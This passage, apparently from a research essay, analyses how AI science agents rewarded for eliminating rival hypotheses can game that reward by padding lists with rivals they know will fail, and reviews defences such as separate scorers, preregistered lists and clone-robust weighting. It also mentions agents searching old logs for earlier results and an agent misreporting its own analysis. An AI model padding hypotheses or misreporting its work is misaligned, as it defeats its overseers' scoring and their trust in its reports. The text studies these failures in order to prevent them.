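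The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, equal to 1 minus the overlap between the symbols in the new problem and those in the original. Near-copies fell below 0.5%. The solver matched the difficulty run's final total of proved theorems with 40% less processor time, but after all 150 rounds it led by only 2,031 theorems to 2,010. Each version was run only once.

Averaged over much of training, the solver was 7.9 theorems behind the difficulty run when the proposer was rewarded only for novelty, and 13.6 ahead with the combined reward. A developer who rewards a proposer only for varied rivals might likewise get a list that is not useful. Symbol overlap would also miss many duplicates in English, since "the particles grew together" and "the metal grains merged" share only the word "the".

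### Where the comparison with rival lists breaks down

Rewarding difficulty pushes a proposer towards complicated problems, whereas rewarding elimination favours rivals that are easy to eliminate. Bailey and colleagues' rule gives no reward for the easiest problems, so it would have discouraged proposing the stuck flow controller from the start.

Problems in self-play also don't share a fixed total of probability, so a pointless theorem wastes some training time without changing any other theorem's score. But equally weighted faults on the catalyst list take probability from A and B and make the decisive test look less valuable.

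Finally, researchers can judge a self-play proposer by how many target theorems the solver goes on to prove, with a program checking each proof. A chemist has no comparable way to measure whether a rival hypothesis was worth including. The analogy supports only the conclusion that a proposer can learn to exploit flaws in its own reward even if it has no part in the scoring.

### How existing systems divide the work

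*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field back to Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes. Adam was a single system that represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. Newer systems commonly divide such work among components that plan, search the literature, write code or criticise. These components have different skills, but they have different incentives only if they are also rewarded differently.

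Co-Scientist, Google's system for proposing biomedical hypotheses, has one of the more elaborate divisions of labour. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Generation agent that writes hypotheses, a Reflection agent that reviews them, and a Ranking agent that compares them in a tournament. Other agents refine the hypotheses, measure how closely they are related, and summarise lessons from the tournament. All the agents run on Google's Gemini models.

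The tournament rates hypotheses with Elo, the system used in chess, so a hypothesis gains points when it wins a comparison and drops points when it loses. A doomed rival gains no points for being ruled out, so there is no elimination reward to exploit. The length of the list can still affect the ratings. Under the usual Elo rules, the winner gains as many points as the loser drops, so the average stays the same. If hypotheses A and B start at 1,200, and six weak rivals join at 1,200 and fall to 1,100, then A and B rise to an average of 1,500 without having improved.

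Gottweis and colleagues state that Co-Scientist doesn't directly optimise the rating, and that the rating isn't based on independent ground truth. In their tests, Co-Scientist's ratings rose with computing time and clearly overtook those of other models. Human experts also ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 problems. They preferred Co-Scientist overall, but by a small margin, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 2.5 is the midpoint.

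People also kept control of the laboratory work. Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates for leukaemia. Five went on to laboratory tests, and three of those inhibited the cancer cells. When people control the tests, the proposing agent can't set up easy ones for its own hypotheses.

Albert, a system built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, leaves more of the conflict in place. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how it investigates virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. An Explorer makes initial observations. A Theorist then writes several hypotheses and designs experiments for them, a Director decides which to test and when to stop, and a Technician runs the chosen experiment. The Theorist could therefore propose a stuck flow controller along with a plan to check the log. The Director could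 refuse to run that check, but not if it simply maximised expected information gain over a list of equally weighted hypotheses.

Rowstron and Chadha separated the roles so that they could trace a failure to bad hypotheses, poor selection, weak execution or information lost in summaries. They did not do it to prevent padding, and Albert receives no reward for eliminating rivals. But its scoring allows another kind of padding, because separate models count how many of a world's hidden rules the final theory contains and deduct nothing for wrong ones. A theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three correct rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and want to add penalties for false claims.

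*HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposing and testing agents separate feedback as well as separate tasks. One agent, the generator, writes hypotheses, and a model called the discriminator scores each one on seven criteria. A hypothesis that no evidence could refute scores zero, whatever its other merits. The agents that design and run the tests improve using a different measure, which compares their conclusions with known answers. The generator therefore gains nothing when a test eliminates one of its hypotheses.

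HypoForge also scores the whole set by its average, so a list doesn't score higher just for being longer. If A and B each score 0.8, adding six faults that score 0.4 lowers the average to 0.5. Adding sixteen duplicates of A that each score 0.8 would leave the average unchanged. If the proposer could choose the length of the list, an average would also discourage it from adding a sensible but lower-scoring rival, such as carbon deposits at 0.7.

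### One model, one reward or one set of files

Using different agents to propose hypotheses and design experiments does little to prevent reward hacking if they share an elimination reward. Under the entropy rule, adding six faults triples their total reward, so if they split it equally, each gets 1.5 bits instead of 0.5. They don't have to communicate or plan together, because training would reinforce long lists in the proposer and log-reading in the designer, as both tend to precede a higher reward.

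Sharing weights during training can also make the roles less separate. Pu and colleagues used one model with two prompts, and so did the coding experiments in *CompassPlay*. In the run that trained only the solver, the proposals still came from weights that changed as the solver learned. Rewarding a designer for eliminations could therefore change how the same model writes lists, even if it is never rewarded for the lists.

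Using copies of one model seems less of a problem if the judge's copy stays fixed. Bailey and colleagues started the proposer, the solver and the guide, which did the judging, from the same model. They briefly trained the guide to format its scores correctly, then left it unchanged, and it kept the problems clean through 200 rounds. They didn't compare it with a guide built on another model, so we don't know whether the shared origin made it miss some faults.

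Using other companies' models provides some independence, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. Albert's graders, which used both Gemini and GPT models, had so far agreed on the score of every run, and people had checked many of the results, but that task has definite answers. For Co-Scientist, four judge models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, all preferred its hypotheses to those of its competitors, while experts preferred them only slightly.

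The proposer and the scorer should have separate rewards but access to the same files. The proposer can earn reward by padding the list of hypotheses with rivals it knows will fail, because it has read the log and the scorer hasn't. An independent scorer with less information than the proposer can therefore increase the reward for padding.

Hiding the log from the proposer is a poorer solution. In early runs, some of Albert's agents searched old logs for results from previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha blocked access to make each run an independent test. That makes sense for a benchmark. In a real laboratory, a proposer without the log couldn't know which faults were sure to be ruled out, but it would still suggest many of them in good faith, and someone else would have to remove them.

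### Separate acceptance and adversarial experiments

These results favour letting one agent propose rivals freely while a second agent decides which ones join the list. The second agent has access to the same files but no share in the elimination reward. Pu and colleagues point out that a gate, which controls what enters, can work together with a guide, which changes what the proposer learns to write. For the catalyst, the second agent would reject the stuck flow controller, merge rewordings of A and admit carbon deposits.

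Fa and Culjak propose requiring serious attempts to refute a claim after it is made. They suggest using the same agent that wrote the analysis as its critic, which leaves the conflict of roles in place. But they also want publishers to require a runnable version of each analysis and to encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim, so that at least this critic would work for someone other than the analysis's author.

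A separate critic also needs a suitable reward. Rewarding it for each alternative explanation it raises gives it the same incentive to pad the list as a proposer rewarded per rival. If the reward comes only when a test overturns the claim, the critic gains nothing by raising equipment faults that the log already rules out. But most sensible rivals turn out to be false, so it would rarely be rewarded for good work. This is the same shortage of feedback that makes elimination rewards attractive.

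The obvious objection is the time and money this would take. Fa and Culjak reply that serious refutation used to take too much of a researcher's time, but an agent can now produce or attack an analysis with almost no effort. That is convincing for new analyses of existing data, but less so for the discriminating experiments they also want, because testing a catalyst for carbon deposits takes laboratory time whoever suggests it. POPPER, which they cite as proof that automated refutation is feasible, has so far run its tests only on existing databases.

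Dividing the work can also lose context. A gatekeeper that doesn't know the chemistry may reject a correct but unfamiliar explanation, and each handover can leave something out. Albert compresses its older records when they approach the limit of what the model can read, which is why Rowstron and Chadha include lost information among the failures they look for. A single agent that remembers the whole investigation avoids some of these losses.

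Fa and Culjak expect that agents will eventually control the entire scientific workflow, designing and running experiments and updating their own beliefs. They regard this as the only robust way to keep analysis from getting ahead of experimental evidence. But it would again give one agent every decision about the list of rival hypotheses and its score, unless the developer kept some of those decisions outside the agent's control.

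## Fixing the hypothesis list before the experiments begin

A developer can also keep the hypothesis list out of an agent's control by requiring that it be finished before the experiments begin and that nobody change it in response to a result. The list is then fixed, as experimental design theory assumes, even if one agent both writes it and designs the experiments.

### What the agent commits to

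For the catalyst, the commitment could be a dated file that the agent can't edit. It would list the rival hypotheses, their weights, the results each one predicts, and the probability below which a hypothesis counts as eliminated. The scorer would compute every reward from that file.

The file needs to include the predictions because a rival such as "operating conditions were unfavourable" can otherwise survive any result. It also needs to include the elimination threshold. After the microscope image, B (sulphur poisoning) has a probability of 10%, so it survives if the file sets the threshold at 5%. An agent that could choose the threshold after seeing the image would set it at 15%, eliminate B and collect the reward.

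A closed list stops an agent from adding rivals to fit a result it already knows. If the agent reads a log that shows no faults halfway through the investigation, it can no longer list a stuck flow controller and earn a reward for ruling it out. Closing the list also stops the agent from repeatedly adding rivals and eliminating them. An agent that added 142 faults one at a time could earn 83 bits under the entropy rule, but a closed list of 144 equally weighted entries can yield at most 7.2 bits in total.

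Fixing the list doesn't stop the agent from padding it beforehand. If the agent has already read the log, it can include six faults that the log rules out and still earn 2 bits for eliminating them. The developer could refuse to score any data that existed when the agent committed to the list, including the log. The agent could then pressure-test the valve and recalibrate the temperature sensor, already knowing how those checks would turn out. It would earn the same 2 bits, though the checks would take more work than reading a file.

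Committing the hypothesis list before any data exist protects the developer against padding only if the weights are also sensible. Suppose the agent commits its list before the next reactor run, and plant records show that equipment faults cause only 2% of activity losses. Equal weights would give the six faults on the list a combined probability of 75%, so an agent that knew the records would expect to earn 1.97 bits under the KL rule by reading the log. If the scorer took the weights from the records, the agent would expect only 0.14 bits.

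### Preregistration for people

Human researchers already use a similar procedure called preregistration, in which they publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Clinical researchers adopted it first, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists and economists followed after many published findings in their fields failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did.

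Preregistration restricts HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which a researcher adds a hypothesis because the data already support it. An agent padding its list instead picks hypotheses because the data already refute them. A dated list makes both practices detectable by showing when each hypothesis was added.

According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is some evidence that preregistration reduces selective reporting, but careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister, so the comparison doesn't prove that preregistration caused the difference.

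Vaccaro wants researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents to preregister them too. Recruiting human participants costs enough to discourage researchers from trying every design, but another trial with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. In a simulation, she tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. A researcher could have reported only a few combinations that agreed and presented the finding as robust.

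In her template, she also asks researchers to disclose what they did before registering, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. She argues that trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

A similar disclosure would help with padding before the commitment. The catalyst file could record which documents the proposer had opened and which drafts of the list it had discarded. The scorer could then read the same documents, including the reactor log, before setting the weights. The developer's software should keep this record, because GPT-6-Luna's inaccurate account of its own analysis showed that agents don't reliably describe their own choices.

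### Committing before the test model exists

Preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, which is a problem when a language model produces the data. A researcher can run the analysis on a released model at any time, adjust the prompt until the result looks right, and then register the analysis.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to an analysis before the model they will test has been released. Researchers develop the analysis on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model meets it.

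The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where the effect a researcher might want to find did not exist. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of daily food diaries. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

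| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The food-diary results may reflect chance more than differences between models. Only about 24% of usable results in that task reached the 53% threshold, so about three quarters of the hacks would have failed on the next model even if success on one model didn't predict success on the next. This doesn't undermine the protocol, whose purpose is to stop a researcher from choosing a lucky result. But a new model alone isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least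 one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher who waited without committing to one could search again.

A dishonest researcher could register many analyses privately and publish only the one that succeeds. AsPredicted partly guards against this by blocking near-duplicate submissions, and OSF does so by making registrations public after a delay. An AI agent could write twenty hypothesis lists in a minute, so a developer should accept one list per question and keep the register outside the agent's control.

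This protocol is most relevant to hypothesis lists when a language model sets the weights. A proposer with access to the current scorer could reword "stuck flow controller" until the scorer gave it a high probability. That search would be less useful if the proposer had to commit to the wording before the next scorer existed. The median wait for a new model in the study was about ten days, which is acceptable for a final test but too long for every turn of an experiment loop.

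### Commitments inside an automated system

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a short-lived commitment of this kind in *The Agentic Scientist*, a system from Sakana AI. An ideation agent reads the earlier results but can't run experiments. It writes a "contract" with one falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a set of criteria for checking the work. The software rejects contracts with missing fields. An execution agent then tests the hypothesis within a fixed budget and must add each new version of the program without overwriting the old ones.

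The system also checks that the data used to choose among programs differ from the data used for the final evaluation. Its predecessor, The AI Scientist v2, had access to experiments' test results when choosing among them.

Each contract covers only one cycle, and the ideation agent can write the next one in response to what happened. The system also drafts its own criteria, so it could commit to an easy test. Each contract has a single hypothesis, and nobody rewards the system for eliminating rivals, so the design shows only that developers can build a commitment into an automated loop. Lange and colleagues didn't test whether this commitment prevents padding of the hypothesis list.

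### Training on a self-written list or a fixed one

Two recent training methods let us compare a hypothesis list that changes with the agent to one that doesn't. Both train language models to play Twenty Questions, in which a player asks questions to identify a hidden target, and reward them for informative questions.

The self-written list comes from *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a method that involves no training. The model writes possible targets, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, removes duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. The weights are equal because the model's own probabilities are heavily concentrated on a few possibilities. The model then writes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest expected information gain. On average, this method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over asking the model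 for its next question.

Calculating all this during a game is slow. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) introduced ASIG, a method that instead used the calculation as a training reward, so that the model would learn to ask good questions directly. Three months later, in October 2026, *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues) presented AR-BED, which uses a fixed list of hypotheses.

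Both methods calculate a question's expected information gain as

H(Σ w(θ) · p(y | θ, x)) − Σ w(θ) · H(p(y | θ, x))

Here x is the question, y the answer, θ a possible target and w(θ) its weight. H is entropy, as before. The formula starts with the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the target. If eight of 15 equally weighted animals are certainly mammals and the other seven certainly aren't, "Is it a mammal?" scores almost 1 bit. "Is it cute?" scores 0 if yes and no are equally likely for every animal, because knowing the animal wouldn't help predict the answer.

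The two methods get the inputs to this formula from different places.

| | ASIG | AR-BED |
|---|---|---|
| List | 15 targets drawn from a set that the model in training writes and filters at each turn | The same 200 animals throughout |
| Weights | Equal | Equal at the start, then updated after each answer |
| Probability of each answer | From the model in training | From GPT-5 |
| Separate reward for guessing the target | +5 for a correct guess, −1 for any other question | None |
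| What the reward trains | The question | The reasoning and the question |

ASIG scales the information reward to run from 0 to 1. The guessing reward is a weighted average over three questions. The model earns about 0.79 if it guesses correctly on the third question and −1 if it never guesses correctly. Guessing correctly therefore matters more than any possible difference in information gain. ASIG also trains on the guessing reward alone for the first 20 of its 40 rounds.

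When a model writes its own list of hypotheses, a question can seem to reveal more than it does. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the target is a giraffe, and the remaining possibilities all have short necks. Asking whether the animal has a long neck would give 0.47 bits. But if the model lists 15 targets that fit the earlier answers, about half of them with long necks, and weights them equally, the same question appears to give almost 1 bit.

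Training adds another problem, which Kriz and colleagues express as a sum. Let R be the reward for a game, p the probability of the model playing it that way, and J the average reward. When the model's weights also determine the reward calculation, the gradient that training follows is

∇J = E[R · ∇log p] + E[∇R]

The first term comes from playing in ways that score better, and the second comes from changing how the score is calculated. The second term is zero when the hypothesis list and its probabilities come from outside the agent.

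ASIG leaves the model little room to exploit this. Its updates reinforce the questions, not the lists, so the lists could change only as a side effect of using the same weights for both. Every calculation uses 15 targets, so a longer list doesn't increase the reward, and the reward for a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1 bit.

### What the comparison shows

ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on animals and plants that it hadn't seen in training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG beat BED-LLM on animals at both sizes but not on plants, and played at least 25 times faster. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the information and guessing rewards to future work.

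AR-BED identified 43.3% of animals and 40.7% of plants within 20 questions, although its reward list contained only animals. It also did better than the untrained model on celebrities and countries. The test animals weren't targets in training, but they were on the list of 200 animals used to calculate the reward, so the plants are the better test of whether the skill carries over.

For comparison, Kriz and colleagues then trained ASIG without its guessing reward. When the model answered without reasoning first, ASIG did no better than the untrained model. Allowing it to reason during the game helped a lot, but AR-BED still did better on animals, plants and countries, and about equally well on celebrities.

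This result favours AR-BED as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the fixed list contributed. GPT-5, which supplied AR-BED's probabilities, is much stronger than the small Gemma model being trained. AR-BED also trained the model's reasoning, whereas ASIG trained only its questions. And ASIG ran without its guessing reward, which might have kept the model from gaming a list it wrote itself.

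A further test removes one of these differences by training both methods without reasoning. AR-BED still improved on animals, while ASIG did not. The outside list or the outside probabilities therefore seem to help, at least on the animals used to calculate the reward. On plants, AR-BED without reasoning did worse than the untrained model. The error bars come from repeated games with the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

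Kriz and colleagues attribute ASIG's weaker results to the model's poor estimates of which targets are likely and how each would answer. They don't claim that the model manipulated its reward, and don't report how its lists changed during training. To isolate the effect of fixing the list, researchers would need to test a fixed list with the trained model's own probabilities, and a self-written list with GPT-5's probabilities. They could then check whether the self-written lists changed as the reward rose.

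### Rewards for actual results on a fixed list

Even with a fixed list, a reward based on the actual answer can include a bonus for knowledge that the scorer lacks. AR-BED's list had 200 animals, but only 100 of them ever appeared as training targets. Kriz and colleagues show that in such a case the average reward for actual answers is

EIG(q) + D(q‖c)

EIG(q) is the expected information gain calculated from the animals that actually appear. D(q‖c) is the KL divergence between the answers those animals produce and the answers the full list predicts. This divergence generalizes D(r‖q), the unearned bonus that a padding agent collects, to include questions whose answers are uncertain even when the target is known. Rewarding the expected gain calculated from the fixed list removes the bonus.

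In AR-BED, switching from actual to expected gain raised the success rate on animals from 34.0% to 43.3% and also improved performance on plants and countries, but the success rate on celebrities fell from 23.3% to 17.3%. Expected gain is also a less noisy reward, which may explain the improvements even if the bonus played no role.

### The cost of leaving something out

A fixed list can also fail by being too narrow. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals. Both models had to identify animals of any kind. With the mammals-only list, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was the same for every animal on the list. But the question is a very good one when the target could be a bird or an insect.

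On the full range of animals, the mammals-only model succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on varied animals. It did worse on non-mammals than an untrained model. It also did worse on mammals than the model trained on varied animals, perhaps because the varied list taught that model to ask about a wider range of features. The narrow list also limited the training targets to mammals, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of seeing fewer kinds of animal.

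The catalyst list has the same weakness if it contains only A and B. If both predict the same reading on the test for carbon deposits, the agent would get no reward for running that test. It would then have no reason to run it, even though the result could show that the list was incomplete.

Training on a list of possible answers can help even when the true answer isn't on it. In a separate test, the team trained a model on three lists of 50 diseases and had it question simulated patients. It led to four more correct diagnoses than the untrained model did in 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the skin-disease list, and five more in 92 cases from other specialties. These small gains suggest that a varied list can teach useful habits of questioning. During an actual investigation, however, an explanation missing from the list can't receive any probability.

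Fixing a list also preserves any duplicates already in it. AR-BED's 200 animals include both "honey bee" and "honeybee", and 12 kinds of tiger, two of which (Siberian and Amur) are the same animal. With equal weights, tigers start with 6% of the probability and the giraffe with 0.5%, so "Is it a tiger?" would yield 0.33 bits as an opening question and "Is it a giraffe?" would yield 0.05. Someone has to remove duplicates before the list is fixed, because they can have this effect even if nobody added them to earn a reward.

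### The catch-all

With a catch-all entry, the catalyst list could give 45% each to A and B and 10% to "something else". AR-BED's fixed list has no such entry, so its reward is exact only if the target is one of the 200 animals. The team's question-writing prompt for BED-LLM includes a warning that the target may not be among the candidates, but the calculation still assigns zero probability to unlisted targets.

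The catch-all is hard to update because Bayes' rule needs the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular. Suppose the microscope shows a dark film on the catalyst, which has only a 2% chance under A and under B. If the scorer also assigns it a 2% chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability stays at 10%. If the scorer treats film and no film as equally likely under the catch-all, its probability rises to 74%. If the scorer divides the possible images into ten equally likely types, it rises to 36%. The catch-all's probability depends more here on how the scorer categorizes the results than on the chemistry, which is another case of partition dependence.

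A scorer could avoid inventing this number by using the catch-all only to flag that the list may be incomplete. The committed file might require the agent to reopen the list whenever a result had less than a 5% chance under every named rival. The dark film would trigger that rule. The file would have to define the possible results broadly, because any image described in enough detail is improbable under every hypothesis.

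The agent shouldn't earn a reward for reducing the probability of the catch-all hypothesis. No experiment rules out every unlisted explanation, and an agent rewarded for lowering that probability would have a reason to avoid surprising results.

### Changing the list after it closes

Scientists often think of the right explanation only after seeing a strange result, so a hypothesis list should be open to change. Vaccaro asks researchers to label each analysis as confirmatory (testing a hypothesis stated in advance) or exploratory (looking for new hypotheses). The same distinction suggests a way to amend the list.

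Each change to the list would create a new dated version, and the old versions would remain on file. Suppose version 1 contains A, B and the catch-all, and the dark film in the microscope image leads the agent to add carbon deposits in version 2. The scorer still scores the image against version 1, but scores a later experiment that burns off the film against version 2. The agent therefore can't earn any reward by adding a rival chosen to match or contradict a result it has already seen.

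This rule should apply to the reward, not to the chemist's beliefs. The film is evidence for carbon deposits and should inform what to test next. But the agent wrote the hypothesis to explain the film, so the film can't also count as a successful test of it.

New rivals should take their weight from the catch-all, so that adding them doesn't reduce the weight of A and B. Because the added faults can only share the catch-all's weight, this also limits the gain from late padding under the KL rule, though not under the entropy rule. The developer has to decide whether to refill the catch-all. Refilling it lets the agent pad the list again, but if it stays empty, there is no weight for a serious explanation proposed later.

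Scoring added hypotheses only on later data doesn't stop the agent from adding a valve fault and then running a pressure test it knows the valve will pass. Preventing that requires a penalty for late additions or a better check of what the agent already knew. The rule can also delay credit for a good idea. If the microscope work used up the only sample of spent catalyst, the agent could get no credit for proposing carbon deposits until another reactor run produced another sample.

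## Scoring rules that ignore duplicates and charge for additions

A fixed hypothesis list keeps any duplicates it started with and can leave a good late idea without credit. A developer can instead leave the list open and change the scoring formula. Some formulas give duplicates no extra value, while others deduct points for each hypothesis the agent adds. No known experiment tests either change on an agent rewarded for ruling out rival hypotheses it proposed. The case for them is mostly mathematical, and the catalyst figures below are again invented.

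### Scoring answers instead of hypotheses

Several hypotheses may give the same answer to the chemist's question. In 2010, Golovin, Krause and Ray introduced equivalence class edge cutting, which scores an experiment by how well it separates answers. The scorer sorts the hypotheses into classes, one for each answer, and draws a line between each pair of hypotheses in different classes. Each line's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An experiment cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and its score is the total weight of the lines it cuts.

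If A (grown particles) and B (sulphur poisoning) each have a probability of 0.5, a single line of weight 0.25 joins them, and the decisive test cuts it. If the agent splits A into 16 duplicates at 1/32 each, 16 lines of weight 1/64 run to B, and their weights still add up to 0.25. The test cuts all of them whether it rules out A or B, so the score is still 0.25. Under the entropy rule, the agent's score after the same split was 3 bits if the test ruled out A and −1 bit if it ruled out B.

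The general proof takes one line. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the variants of A, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the variants of B, the lines between the two classes weigh

Σᵢ Σⱼ P(aᵢ) · P(bⱼ) = P(A) · P(B)

The total depends only on the probability of each class, so splitting a class into variants does not change the total as long as their probabilities add up to the class's original probability. If the scorer instead gives all 17 entries equal weight, the total falls to 0.055.

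Grouping hypotheses into classes also limits the reward for trivial distinctions. If A's variants predict 16 different bands of particle size, an image that shows which band is correct scores 0.25, the same as one that only separates A from B. Once B is ruled out, there are no classes left to separate, so measuring the size more finely earns no reward.

The basic method has a loophole. The agent could list A and B twice each, once with "and this coin will land heads" and once with "tails". A toss that lands heads rules out half of A's probability and half of B's. Only one line remains, and the total weight falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The toss therefore scores 0.19, even though A and B are still equally likely. The scorer can close the loophole by rescaling the surviving probabilities to add up to 1 before weighing the remaining lines. In this example, the remaining line then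 weighs 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which equals the total before the toss, so the score is zero.

Someone other than the agent needs to define the classes. If the question is whether to buy cleaner feed gas, A and the equipment faults belong in one class, because none of them is a reason to buy it. With six equally weighted faults on the list, the rescaled method gives the agent −0.14 for ruling them out, because the chemist's decision becomes less certain. But if the question is what caused the loss of activity, each fault is a separate answer. The agent then gets 0.19 for ruling out all six, and still gets the usual 0.25 for the decisive test. Padding the list once therefore raises the agent's total, though it can never double it, because the items on any list have a combined weight of less than 0.5.

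### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied duplicate candidates for decades. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) begins with Oregon's 1934 election for governor. A Republican who had lost his party's primary ran as an independent and split about 61% of the vote with the party's nominee. The Democrat won with the remaining 39%.

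Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. In 1987, Tideman defined a voting rule as independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or whether any other candidate wins.

Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters. When the clones a₁ and a₂ both run, they receive three and two first-choice votes, and b wins with four. If a₂ withdraws, a₁ receives five and wins. Counting first-choice votes is therefore not independent of clones. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice, elects a₁ in both cases.

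In Oregon, similar candidates hurt their own side. Weighting hypotheses equally has the opposite effect, because each duplicate of A adds probability to A's side. A clone-independent scorer would keep A at 50% however many times the agent reworded it.

Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone should win. In the 12-voter example, single transferable vote elects a₁ although nine voters prefer a₂. Berker and colleagues study a stricter property, composition consistency, which requires the rule to choose the best group and then the best candidate within it. A scorer that merges duplicates must likewise choose which version to keep. If it keeps a vague wording of A instead of a precise one, A's probability is correct but the designer has less to test.

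### Weights for near-duplicates

The definition of a clone is strict, so an agent can evade it with a small change to a hypothesis. For example, "The particles grew together, mostly near the inlet" is not an exact duplicate of A. To discount such variants, a scorer needs a measure of distance between hypotheses and a rule that splits weight among close neighbours.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, developed one such rule for training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a reward for each answer. The researchers proved that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard algorithm learns. Their remedy treats answers as points in a space and weights each by the size of its Voronoi cell, the share of the space closer to it than to any other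 answer.

In the paper's small case study, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and also stood in for the human judges. Adding near-copies changed the highest-rewarded topic under the standard algorithm from romance to art, while the weighted version's rewards stayed roughly the same.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* also works through an example with points in a square, which we can apply to the catalyst. A hypothesis's horizontal position is the probability it gives to activity staying low after a switch to clean feed gas, and its vertical position is the probability it gives to enlarged particles. B is at (0, 0), the carbon-deposit hypothesis is at (1, 0), and A is at (1, 1). The agent adds a near-copy of A at (0.9, 1).

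Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a different rule, intended mainly for benchmarks that contain several similar tasks. The scorer draws a ball of the same radius around every entry. Each location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the entries whose balls contain it. An entry's weight is its share of all the votes:

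weight(x) = (1/V) ∫ 1/n(z) dz, taken over the ball around x

Here V is the volume that the balls cover together, and n(z) is the number of balls containing the location z. The table compares three rules after the agent adds the near-copy, with two-dimensional balls (discs) of radius 0.3.

| Entry | Equal weights | Voronoi weights | Overlapping discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, sulphur poisoning | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
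| Carbon deposits | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| A, grown particles | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| Near-copy of A | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.19 |
| A and its near-copy together | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| A before the agent added the copy | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

Both clone-robust rules limit how much the combined weight of A and its copy grows. But the Voronoi rule gives the copy 16 times as much weight as the original, because the copy lies between A and most of the square. If a file outside the two tests rules out the copy, the agent scores 0.73 bits under the KL rule with Voronoi weights, compared with 0.42 with equal weights and 0.30 with disc weights. An agent that can choose where to place its variants could therefore gain more from Voronoi weights than from no correction.

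Berriaud and Wattenhofer identify further defects in the Voronoi rule. Its weights depend on where the scorer puts the boundary of the space, and they can jump when a near-copy becomes an exact copy. The disc rule avoids these jumps in Euclidean space, and it gives each entry on a list of n entries a weight of at least 1/n².

The disc rule still lets a near-copy add some weight to its group, here raising it from 0.33 to 0.38. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that some such compromise is unavoidable. Suppose a list has one isolated entry and three close together. If two of the three are almost identical, a rule that exactly preserves the weight of groups treats those two as one, so the three receive about 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each 1/6. As the whole cluster shrinks, the two versions of the list become almost identical, but their weights stay different.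 They therefore require that close entries have similar weights and that adding a near-copy barely affects distant entries, but not that the group's total stay exactly the same.

They leave the choice of distance to the user. A distance based on wording would miss many duplicates. One based on predictions assigns exact duplicates a distance of zero, but the scorer then has to know what each hypothesis predicts, and the agent may supply those predictions.

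### Why doomed rivals keep their weight

Unlike A and B, the stuck flow controller hypothesis predicts a fault in the reactor log. Any distance measure that includes the log will therefore separate it from A and B, and a rule that discounts similar hypotheses will give it a full share of the weight.

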